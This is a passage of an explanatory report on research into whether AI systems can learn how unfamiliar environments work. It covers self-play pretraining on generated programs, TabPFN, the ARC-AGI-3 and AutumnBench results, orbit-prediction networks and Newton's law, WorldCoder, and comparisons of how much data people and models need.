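Bloem also trained one of the models further on Wikipedia and on the source code of Linux. It reached about the same final loss as a model that started from random weights, but needed about a million fewer sequences to do so. The earlier training had used 20 million artificial sequences, far more than it saved. Bloem argues that one pretrained model could serve many tasks, so the pretraining computation per task would be small.

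### Self-play pretraining

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) let the source of data change as the model improves. They train two transformers together, both from random weights. The generator writes programs, and the learner predicts the bytes those programs print.

The programs are in an extended version of Brainfuck, a language with eight one-character instructions. These move along a row of memory cells, change the number in a cell, repeat a loop, and read or print a byte. Cowsik and colleagues added ten characters that stand for common combinations of instructions, such as clearing a cell. Any string of these characters will run, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and stops after a fixed number of steps. A program can read random bytes, so its output can vary between runs.

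In each round the generator writes about a thousand programs. The machine runs these along with some older programs and slightly altered copies of earlier successes. The learner takes one training step on the outputs, and the generator takes one reinforcement learning step, using a reward for each program. A penalty discourages the generator from departing too far from choosing characters at random. This favours short programs, much as Solomonoff's prior does.

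Rewarding programs whose output is hard to predict would favour those that print random bytes, which are as hard to predict as possible, but the learner can learn nothing from them. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward outputs that would push the learner's weights further in the direction they have been moving. In round 1,000, for example, they calculate how much each weight has changed since round 500. They also calculate the gradient of the loss on the new output, which lists how that loss responds to a small change in each weight. They multiply the two numbers for each weight, add up the products and take the absolute value of the total.

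Suppose a learner has only two weights, and since round 500 the first has grown by 3 while the second hasn't changed. An output with a gradient of (-2, 0) gets a reward of 6. An output the learner can already predict might have a gradient of (-0.1, 0), which gets only 0.3. Random bytes might give (0, -2), which gets nothing. The method works because the effects of learnable patterns accumulate over hundreds of rounds, while the effects of noise tend to cancel out. The actual formula also rescales each weight's contribution the same way the training procedure does.

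Cowsik and colleagues chose this reward after trying several others on small models. In models with one million parameters, self-play reached a loss of 5.34 bits per byte on web text. Training on uniformly random programs reached 7.75, barely better than the 8 bits per byte of uniform guessing. Rewarding each program for the actual fall in loss after one training step gave 7.40, although some of those runs were unstable.

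One control experiment casts some doubt on how much the reward matters. With the rewards shuffled randomly among the programs, the loss on text was 5.96. So about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs must have come from parts of the method other than rewarding the right programs. On images the share was only a little over a third.

### Results on natural data

The largest learner had 24.4 million parameters, could read 4,096 bytes at a time and trained on up to 34.36 billion bytes. That much training takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP by the 6ND rule, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Cowsik and colleagues tested learners of various sizes on natural data and fitted the formula L = E + A/C^b to the lowest loss, L, at each level of compute, C. The table compares the exponents, b, with published values for models trained directly on the same kind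 of data.

| Test data | Exponent from self-play | Exponent from training on such data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| Small colour photographs | 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Program code in C | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Formal mathematical proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

An exponent of 0.123 means that ten times the compute removes about a quarter of the reducible loss, the part above the floor E. In several of these cases, self-play's loss on natural data approaches its floor at least as steeply as the loss from ordinary training does. But self-play has a higher floor, because it supplies no facts about the world.

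The exponents are also rough. The exponent for the same photographs was 0.066 in one encoding and 0.145 in another that differs only in byte order. DNA looks like an outlier because much of the improvement there is trivial. The DNA file uses only eight of the 256 possible byte values, and recognising this alone cuts the loss from 8 bits to 3. The one-million-parameter learner reached 2.29 bits.

Its result of 5.34 bits on text is also modest, since a predictor using only the frequency of each character in English would need about 4.5 to 5 bits. Performance improved steadily with larger learners, but from a very low level.

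Cowsik and colleagues used natural data to choose four settings, including the learning rate and the batch size, but never to adjust the weights. They chose the settings by comparing the loss on web text and DNA, so the results on text and DNA are not entirely blind tests. However, choosing among a thousand combinations can convey at most ten bits of information, so this can't have taught the learner any English.

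The learner could also learn new tasks from examples in its context. It became almost perfect at reversing strings, looking up entries in a list of pairs and tracking a stack (a list where the last item added is the first removed). Given examples of two bytes followed by their sum, it first guessed common bytes and then tried copying. After about four examples it got the lower half of the sum's binary digits right, and after eight it got the upper half right too. This is a small example of working out an unfamiliar rule from modest data. Learners trained on uniformly random programs could do little of this.

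### Why the choice of programs matters

The comparison with uniformly random programs is informative because both methods use the same machine and instructions. In principle, both can produce any computable pattern. However, the loss fell much more slowly with random programs as training compute grew.

Cowsik and colleagues looked for familiar mathematical sequences in the output to see why. Among 164 million random programs, they found 1,526 that printed arithmetic sequences, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but none that printed Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. The self-play generator had produced examples of those last four by round 512, after writing about half a million programs. A universal prior gives every pattern some weight, but a learner with limited compute may never encounter the useful ones unless something directs the search.

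The generator also kept improving. Cowsik and colleagues trained new learners on fixed collections of programs from different stages of self-play. Collections that included later programs had higher epiplexity, and learners trained on them predicted text, audio and images better.

A person can instead direct the search by choosing a suitable kind of artificial data. Cowsik and colleagues tested this with random grammars, sets of rules that build strings by putting phrases inside larger phrases. Learners trained on these strings beat self-play on text and code, which also have nested phrases. This advantage came from human knowledge about how language works. That knowledge was of little use for images, music and speech, where self-play did much better.

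### Universal structure and contingent facts

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by dividing what a model learns from natural data into two parts. Universal structure, such as repetition, nesting and counting, turns up in many kinds of data. Contingent facts belong to one particular world or dataset, such as the spelling of "radiator" or the year a war ended. They give each part its own term in the scaling law:

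L = E + A/N^a + B/F^b + G/U^g

F is the effective amount of factual information in the training data, and U is the effective amount of universal structure. Ordinary text increases both, but self-play increases only U, so the term B/F^b never shrinks and becomes part of the minimum loss that self-play can reach.

Compute alone can't supply facts such as which of many possible spellings English speakers settled on. A program that runs without any input from the world carries no information about them, so a self-play model can learn them only from its context.

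Compute can supply universal structure, but this helps only if models don't learn enough of it from ordinary training. Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that they don't, because the exponents from self-play resemble those from natural data, but the exponents are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. A more direct test is to teach a model universal structure first and then train it on natural data. If ordinary training teaches too little universal structure, this model should keep its advantage over one trained only on natural data as training continues.

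Cowsik and colleagues tried this with their 24.4-million-parameter model. After self-play, training on environmental sounds converged after 320 million bytes instead of 496 million, and training on photographs after 421 million instead of 588 million. Each collection held only about 150 million bytes, so the model saved a little over one pass through data it was already reading several times. By the end of training, its advantage in loss over a model trained without self-play had shrunk considerably. The self-play had used roughly a hundred times as many bytes as it saved in these two cases.

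In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language. They trained a small model of the GPT-2 design on one kind of non-language data and then on English, Dutch and Chinese text from a contest in data-efficient learning. The best kinds were piano music, artificial grammars and cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a fixed local rule. With these, the model needed about 60% as many tokens, including the non-language ones, to reach the final loss of a model trained on the text alone.

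The lower loss did not reliably improve scores on tests of grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge. Training first on English Wikipedia instead lowered the loss by much more and raised scores by a little over one percentage point. Even training first on random numbers lowered the loss slightly, so part of the benefit may come from more convenient starting weights rather than from anything the model learned about structure.

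Natural data also seem to teach universal structure well. Bloem found that training on Wikipedia or Linux code improved a model's predictions on unrelated datasets. Together, these results suggest that compute can supply some of this structure, but small models soon learn much of it from natural data anyway. Using compute this way could be more valuable in fields where natural data are scarce.

### Prior-fitted networks

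Prediction from tables of data is one such field. A hospital may want to predict from test results which patients with a rare disease will need surgery, but have records of only a few hundred. Noah Hollmann and colleagues built TabPFN for problems like this. It is a prior-fitted network, meaning it trains only on artificial data drawn from a prior that its designers wrote.

The version of TabPFN published in *Nature* in 2025 trained on about 130 million artificial tables. A random network of causes and effects generated each table, and the model learned to predict hidden entries from the rest. When a researcher gives it a real table in which some rows lack the answer, it fills in the missing answers without any change to its weights. On classification problems with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours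 of tuning. A successor from November 2025, TabPFN-2.5, handles up to 50,000 rows. Other researchers have applied the approach to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a death.

TabPFN is the clearest practical success for amortised inference. Within its tabular format, it meets the definition of general modelling. But it depends on people having already organised the system being modelled into rows and columns, and on a prior that suits real tables.

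Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, extended the approach to text. They trained a transformer with about 300 million parameters on 150 billion bytes from artificial languages, with a new language for every sequence. Each language is a small random network of 8 to 32 nodes. Each node updates by calculating a new value from a few of the others, using a randomly chosen equation with a little noise. At every step, eight of the nodes supply one bit each of the next byte. Some nodes update only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which creates long-range patterns like those in real text.

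The model never trained on any real language, so it had to learn each one from its context, which could hold about a million bytes. Its loss on Wikipedia in six languages started at 8 bits per byte and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes, or about 200,000 words in English. Modern language models achieve lower losses. Measuring loss per byte makes some languages look easier than others, because a character takes three bytes in Hindi or Chinese but usually one in English.

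The same model compressed six other kinds of data better than three general-purpose methods. On program code it needed 1.54 bits per byte, against 1.82 for the best of the three, a standard compressor called PPMd. On DNA it needed 1.94, against 1.99 for a method based only on pairs of neighbouring symbols. It also learned to predict which numbers are prime, using 0.28 bits per number, against 0.37 for a predictor based only on how quickly primes become rarer. It could not predict the digits of pi at all, although a short program can generate them.

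The model needed a lot of context to show these abilities. After 8,192 examples showing which of two three-digit numbers is larger, it was right 97% of the time when one number was twice the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. A person who can read numbers would understand the task after a few examples at most. Training on artificial languages had taught the model to pick up statistical patterns flexibly, but the model did not reliably find the simple rule behind them.

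Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also chose their prior's settings by checking how well models transferred to natural language. Their experiment used more human guidance than that of Cowsik and colleagues, because people also designed its equations, the timing of its nodes and the form of its output. Neither experiment shows that a fully general prior would do as well with the same compute.

### What remains unknown at larger scale

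The artificial-language model took roughly 3 × 10^20 FLOP to train, about 1/2,000 of Chinchilla's training compute, and the self-play models took far less. If the self-play exponent for text held, halving the reducible loss would take about 280 times the compute, and a further 100,000-fold increase in compute would shrink the loss to about a quarter of its present reducible size. No one has tested whether the trend continues that far. Scaling laws for ordinary pretraining can extrapolate well. For example, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used a small fraction of its compute.

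Self-play might not scale as predictably, because more complex patterns need longer programs, which are harder to find by trial and error and slower to run. The generator found Fibonacci sequences quickly, but they take only a dozen or so instructions. Cowsik and colleagues think larger models may need a more expressive programming language, in which the generator can build on its earlier programs. Such a language could make the trend steeper, since short programs in it could do much more.

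The value of a head start could also change with scale. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, including much code and mathematics, so they may already have learned most of the universal structure that self-play could teach. But developers are running short of new text, and programs can generate unlimited data. The experiments so far have compared self-play against starting from random weights or training on small amounts of natural data, but not against the best use of the same compute on a large natural dataset.

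Finally, all of these models predict sequences that someone else has chosen, whereas a person with an unfamiliar heating panel also decides which dial to turn. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends Li and Teng's limit to learners that choose actions, and shows that errors can multiply when a rare environment is combined with actions that were rare in training. A self-play generator could in principle write interactive environments as well as sequences, but a learner would then have to explore them, and existing results don't show how much more compute that would take.

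## Tests of whether AI systems can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves

Researchers can test for general modelling by putting a system into a small, unfamiliar world without instructions and checking what it learns by acting there. On ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of this kind, leading language models scored below 1% in the spring of 2026, and one scored 99.9% in September. Other tests show that networks that predict well often haven't found the rules behind their data.

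### Telling a model from a good forecast

The guest in the cottage might notice that the radiator warms up at seven every morning. She could then predict this perfectly, however many mornings we tested her, without knowing what the left dial does. But her forecasts would fail as soon as somebody reset the timer, and they wouldn't help her heat the room at noon.

A better test is to put the learner in a new environment and leave it to discover both the rules and the goal, or to change one rule partway through and ask when the change happened. The tester can also ask about interventions, such as which actions would lead to a state that nobody has observed yet. If the learner is a trained network, another test is to teach it a related task from a few examples, because a network that has found the underlying rules should quickly learn anything that follows from them.

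### ARC-AGI-3

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule transforms them, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's foundation ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid and can take a few kinds of action, but isn't told the rules or the goal.

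ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and people solved all of them. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with a human baseline. The baseline was originally the second-best human player, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, so the foundation changed it to the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. Scores from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

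The early scores were very low. ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8%.

Part of the problem was the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and actions back to the game. The Decoder reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning between turns and summarised old material instead of cutting it off (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first on the official leaderboard. Similarly, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% alone and 100% as part of NVIDIA's agent system, AVO (NVIDIA, 2026).

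ARC Prize tested the next OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in both ways. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. The table shows some of the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for a set of games it does not publish. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

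| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Maximum effort was the cheapest setting with both harnesses, presumably because a model that works out a game's rules needs fewer turns. The benchmark has 135 games in total, so the 99.9% run cost at least $139 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

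With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that the updated GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November.

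Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from software around the model. The objection matters for comparing products, but less for assessing general modelling, because the Provider Adapter contains no information about the games. It lets the model remember its own thoughts, which human players do without trying. The standard harness tests the narrower ability to decide what to write down before forgetting everything else.

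Astra's notes also give some evidence that it models the games instead of getting through them by chance. It invented a shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. One note listed, in order, three changes to make to the lengths of movable parts.

### AutumnBench

A player can win a game without understanding most of it, so Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separate exploring from testing. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds. Some are like arcade games and others imitate plant growth or sandcastles, and 17 of them involve chance. The player first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no score and no goal, and can reset the world at any time. It then faces one of three tasks:

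- It watches a recording with parts of the grid hidden and picks the correct final contents from six options.
- It plays a version of the world in which one rule changes partway through, and has to identify the moment of the change.
- It has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.

The player knows which type of task is coming but not the details, so it has to learn how the world behaves in general. There are 129 problems in all.

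Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online. The human score was 90.2%, and the best of the five models in the main experiment, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, tested later, scored 39.9%. It did best at reaching a target arrangement (55.8%) and worst at spotting changed rules (19.8%). An agent that acts at random reaches the target within 1,000 moves about 40% of the time, so the 55.8% is less impressive than it looks.

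The human figure is also generous. Twenty people attempted each problem, while each model had a single attempt. Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of the human scores to represent someone who is making an effort. Nobody scored 90.2% across all the problems.

The records of exploration suggest that the models made too little use of resets and of waiting to see what would happen. People spent about an eighth of their actions on each, while the models spent less than 7% on the two together. Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people also tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would when changing one thing at a time.

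Poor exploration can't be the whole explanation, however. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the worlds' rules at least once, not far below the human figure of 92.5%, but still could not answer questions about them. Warrier and colleagues found that models often identified evidence against the rules they had inferred but kept using those rules.

Warrier and colleagues ranked the original five models by cost per problem and found that average scores rose with cost in 25 worlds but not in the other 18. They conclude that extra computing alone won't fix the failures, but this evidence is weak because the five models differ in much more than cost. The latest model tested, Opus 4.6, also predates the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores; its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 0.18%. Testing a model like Astra on AutumnBench would show how much of that rise carries over to changed rules and worlds that involve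 chance.

### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later found the law of gravity, which explains the ellipses as well as falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that can predict planets' positions has also learned the law of gravity.

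They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals. Each coordinate became one of 7,000 tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, which took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

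The researchers then trained the transformer further to output the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. If the transformer had already been using Newton's law, these examples should have been enough. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses learned the forces well from the same examples, but the transformer predicted them poorly.

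In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used software to search for a formula that fitted the network's output. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced nonsensical formulas, and different samples of solar systems gave different ones. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. The same search applied to the comparison method found Newton's law every time.

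Vafa and colleagues also used a more general test that doesn't depend on forces. They created 100 small datasets whose answers depended only on the true state of the solar system, trained a copy of the network on each, and compared how the copies extrapolated. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

One objection is that a network can't infer a light planet's mass from its orbit around a heavy sun, because the mass hardly affects the path, and without the mass nobody can calculate the size of the force. Two details of the experiments partly answer this. In the first test, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces within each orbit, so the mass did not matter. In a further experiment, they used pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses, and gave the network two true values from each orbit. The resulting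 formula was still wrong, with a force that fell off exponentially with distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues raise a different objection in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026): the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions made the task needlessly hard. The network starts with no information that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501, and has to learn the order of all 7,000 tokens from data. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this order only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. A network that can't measure distances properly has little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

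The researchers therefore trained transformers on numerical coordinates instead of tokens. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the training inputs fixed this, and the predictions became more accurate than with tokens. But the network still did not learn Newton's law. When it received the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the ellipse's dimensions almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only the last two, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse's dimensions.

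This is because two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not how its velocity is changing. To predict the next position accurately, the network has to calculate the acceleration from the force. With 100 positions, it can continue the curve instead. The curve-fitting network also made better long-range predictions, because fitting many points averages out the noise. Training for lower loss would therefore have favoured fitting a curve to the orbit, as Kepler did, over calculating the force, as Newton did.

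The result from Liu and colleagues therefore only partly contradicts that of Vafa and colleagues. Ordinary transformers can represent Newtonian forces, but in this case people had to impose the restriction that the future depends only on the immediate past. Liu and colleagues also looked for the force inside the network, which requires knowing what to look for. Unlike Vafa and colleagues, they did not test whether the network could use it for new tasks.

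The board game Othello gives a simpler example of the same problem. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on millions of games written as lists of moves, and the networks learned to predict legal moves about 90% of the time or more. When they had to draw the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The networks had lost much of the information about the board that they didn't need for predicting the next move.

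### When competence requires a model

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General Agents Need World Models* (2025) that agents can't have some kinds of competence without a model of their environment. The theorem applies to agents that pursue many different goals, not to networks that predict.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. A goal can consist of up to n steps that the agent has to achieve in order. Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 - δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

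√( 2P(1 - P) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)) ).

The proof works like a series of bets. Suppose an agent in the cottage can choose between two goals, which are to press the left button and then have the radiator respond to the dial at most 30 times in 100 tries, or to press the right button and then have it respond more than 30 times. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. Repeating the choice with thresholds of 31, 32 and so on shows where the agent switches buttons. If it switches at about 60, the probability that the radiator responds to the dial must be about 0.6.

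For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, goals of 101 steps determine the probability to within 0.075, and goals of 10,001 steps determine it to within 0.0075. This does not apply to agents that only pursue one-step goals, which Richens and colleagues showed can be optimal without their behaviour determining the probabilities.

The assumptions are strict. The agent must see the complete state of the environment. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The guest can't see inside the boiler, so her situation doesn't meet the first assumption. The competence condition also covers every goal up to the given length, including pointless ones such as making the radiator respond at most 30 times. ARC-AGI-3 has only one goal per level, so even a perfect score doesn't meet this condition.

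The theorem implies that AI systems can't become good at nearly everything in an environment while relying entirely on shortcuts like those of the orbit network. But it describes agents that already have this ability, and doesn't show how much data or computing they need to acquire it. The model it guarantees could also be spread through billions of weights in a form that nobody can read.

### Models written as programs

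A learner can instead write its model down explicitly, as a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis built an agent called WorldCoder (2024) on this idea. It works in a loop:

1. The agent acts, at first more or less at random, and records each state, action, result and reward.
2. A language model writes a Python program that is meant to reproduce the records.
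3. The agent runs the program on every record. If a prediction is wrong, the language model sees the error and revises the program.
4. The agent checks whether the program allows any plan that earns a reward. If it doesn't, the language model has to find a version that does and still fits the records.
5. The agent searches for a plan inside the program and carries it out. When something unexpected happens, it adds the result to the records and returns to step 3.

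Step 4 gives the agent a reason to explore. A program that fits the data but predicts no reward would leave the agent with nothing to try. If the program is optimistic, the agent either succeeds or learns something from failing.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, WorldCoder learned to play basic levels within a hundred or so moves, while standard deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million. Much of the difference comes from the language model, whose pretraining data included text about such games. The comparison therefore shows how little new data a learner needs once it has a good prior over programs, but doesn't measure learning from nothing. The approach resembles a practical form of Solomonoff induction, with a language model proposing likely programs in place of a blind search. After learning, it takes little compute to run, since the agent calls the language model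 only when the program needs revision.

WorldCoder assumes that the world involves no chance and that the agent receives a list of objects instead of an image. A single program also becomes hard to revise as a world gets more complicated, because fixing one rule can break another. Wasu Top Piriyakulkij, Ellis and colleagues addressed some of these problems in PoE-World (2025), which writes many small programs, each covering one regularity, such as what happens when a ball meets a wall. Each program gives probabilities for what comes next. The system combines them by raising each program's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying the results together and rescaling them to add up to 1.

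Suppose one program predicts that the ball will keep moving right, giving right a probability of 0.8 and left 0.2. Another program accounts for the wall and gives right 0.1 and left 0.9. If their weights are 1 and 2, the products are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for right and 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162 for left, so the combined model gives left a probability of about 95%. The system adjusts the weights to fit the data and drops programs that contribute little. From short demonstrations, it learned usable models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and could plan in levels it had not seen. It still needed other software to turn the screen into a list of objects.

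Even a perfect program would not be enough, because an agent would still have to calculate with it. Warrier and colleagues gave one agent the source code of every AutumnBench world, and the agent did worse than people on all three types of task. For the hidden-grid task it ran the code up to 10,000 times to allow for chance, and for planning it searched only ten moves ahead.

By 2026 general-purpose language models could write such programs without a special loop. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat, and then a model of the moving patrols. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what it observed. The Duck, an agent from the company Tufa Labs, also wrote code and was among the winners of an early ARC-AGI-3 prize. It used an open model with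 27 billion parameters that runs on local hardware. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools hurt the agent's performance, and credited its gains to better base models and the ability to process images.

Running code isn't essential for worlds of this size, though, since Astra reached 99.9% using only its reasoning and notes. Programs may matter more when a world is too large to simulate in words, or when people want to inspect the system's model of it.

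### Very small networks

Small models can also solve some ARC puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters, making it far smaller than a leading language model, and was not trained on language. ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The network keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the numbers several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses them to improve the draft, and repeats this process up to 16 times. During training, it gets feedback on each improved draft, not just the last. Its predecessor, the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two networks running at different speeds, which its designers compared to the brain.

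Ablations are experiments that remove one part of a system to find out how much it matters. ARC Prize ran several on the predecessor in 2025 and found that the two-speed design contributed little. Replacing it with an ordinary transformer of the same size gave a score within a few percentage points of the original. Revising the answer repeatedly mattered far more, and going from one pass to eight roughly doubled the score.

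In Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations, the full model solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. Using two networks instead of one reduced this to 82.4%, and using four layers instead of two reduced it to 79.5%. Passing the training signal back through only the final step of each round, as the predecessor did, reduced it to 56.5%. A smaller network did better here because a larger one could more easily memorise the training set, which had only about a thousand puzzles.

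These results are less relevant to general modelling than they appear from the scores. Both networks train on the example grids of the puzzles they will be tested on, along with hundreds of altered copies of each. When ARC Prize trained the predecessor on the evaluation puzzles alone, its score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of its ability came from fitting those particular puzzles, not from skills learned elsewhere. Neither network could solve a new puzzle without further training.

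CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, uses no pretraining at all. It trains a new network on each puzzle, looking for the shortest description of the grids. It solves 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, depending on the set, but only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Preferring short descriptions is thus enough to solve some puzzles from two or three examples, as the theory of Solomonoff induction would suggest. The harder puzzles seem to require either much more search or knowledge from outside the puzzle.

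### Training for the test

Developers can train for any of these benchmarks. Keeping the test games secret stops a model from memorising solutions, but a developer can write thousands of similar games and use reinforcement learning on them, since software can easily check who wins. This would again be amortised inference, trained on games instead of random programs. The resulting model might master new grid games in minutes but be no better at working out how an unfamiliar heating panel behaves.

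There are signs that training data already include such material. ARC Prize (2025) found that a model used the correct colours for the numbers in ARC grids, although its input didn't include the colours. Scores also rise quickly once a benchmark attracts attention. The winning entry in the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test. All the winning systems run without an internet connection, so they can't have relied on the largest commercial models during the test.

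Low scores can also be misleading. Changing two settings was enough to triple GPT-5.6 Sol's July 2026 score of 7.8%, so the original score didn't show that language models can't explore.

Astra's result shows that a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of small, unfamiliar games from less experience than a typical person needs. In this limited setting, current methods have closed the gap in modelling unfamiliar systems. The score does not measure how efficiently models learn from data during pretraining. The ARC-AGI-3 games also have definite goals and no element of chance, and ARC Prize does not regard the result as general intelligence.

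Comparing learning algorithms requires keeping the training data the same. Vafa and colleagues did this on a small scale with five kinds of network that learned to follow a marker moving along a line of five positions. All five predicted only legal moves. The researchers then trained each network further on a few examples and measured how consistently it treated sequences that ended at the same position alike, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The LSTM, an older design than the transformer, scored 0.78, while the transformer scored 0.48. The LSTM had learned a better model from the same data, but a test of next-move accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

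## How much data people and models need to learn the same things

A leading language model trains on roughly 100,000 times as much language as a person hears and reads by the age of 18. This gap depends heavily on what one counts, and it looks much smaller if one compares an adult learning something new with a model that has already finished pretraining. Extra computing can make up for missing data. Researchers training models on about a childhood's worth of text have matched the results of ordinary training on 13 times as much, but they used a very large amount of computing to do it.

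### A childhood of language

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he estimates is close to a million times as many.

Patel's human figure is about right if people are awake for 15 hours a day. Eighteen years then contain about 99,000 waking hours and 197 million words, or about 260 million tokens. But 2,000 words per waking hour is a high average. Recordings of young children suggest that they hear only a few million words a year from adults, less than half of Patel's rate. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, 180,000 times Patel's human total. A million-fold gap would require 200 trillion tokens, which is towards the upper end of his range.

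These ratios compare how much data each learner receives, not how much it needs to reach a given level. A model's training text covers law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, and nobody learns all of that from 200 million tokens, so some of the extra data goes toward covering more subjects. When people and models are compared at the same level of performance, the ratio varies a great deal from one skill to another.

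### Counting what people see

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting this sensory input would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Over 18 years of waking life, 10 to 100 billion tokens is 28 to 280 a second. Qwen3's training text would be only 360 to 3,600 times as large as that total.

If we count raw information instead, a person receives more data than a model. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 18 years, that comes to 3.5 × 10^15 bits from one eye alone. At about four bits per token, 36 trillion tokens hold 1.4 × 10^14 bits, so the person receives about 25 times as much. However, most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier, and nobody has a good estimate of how much is new.

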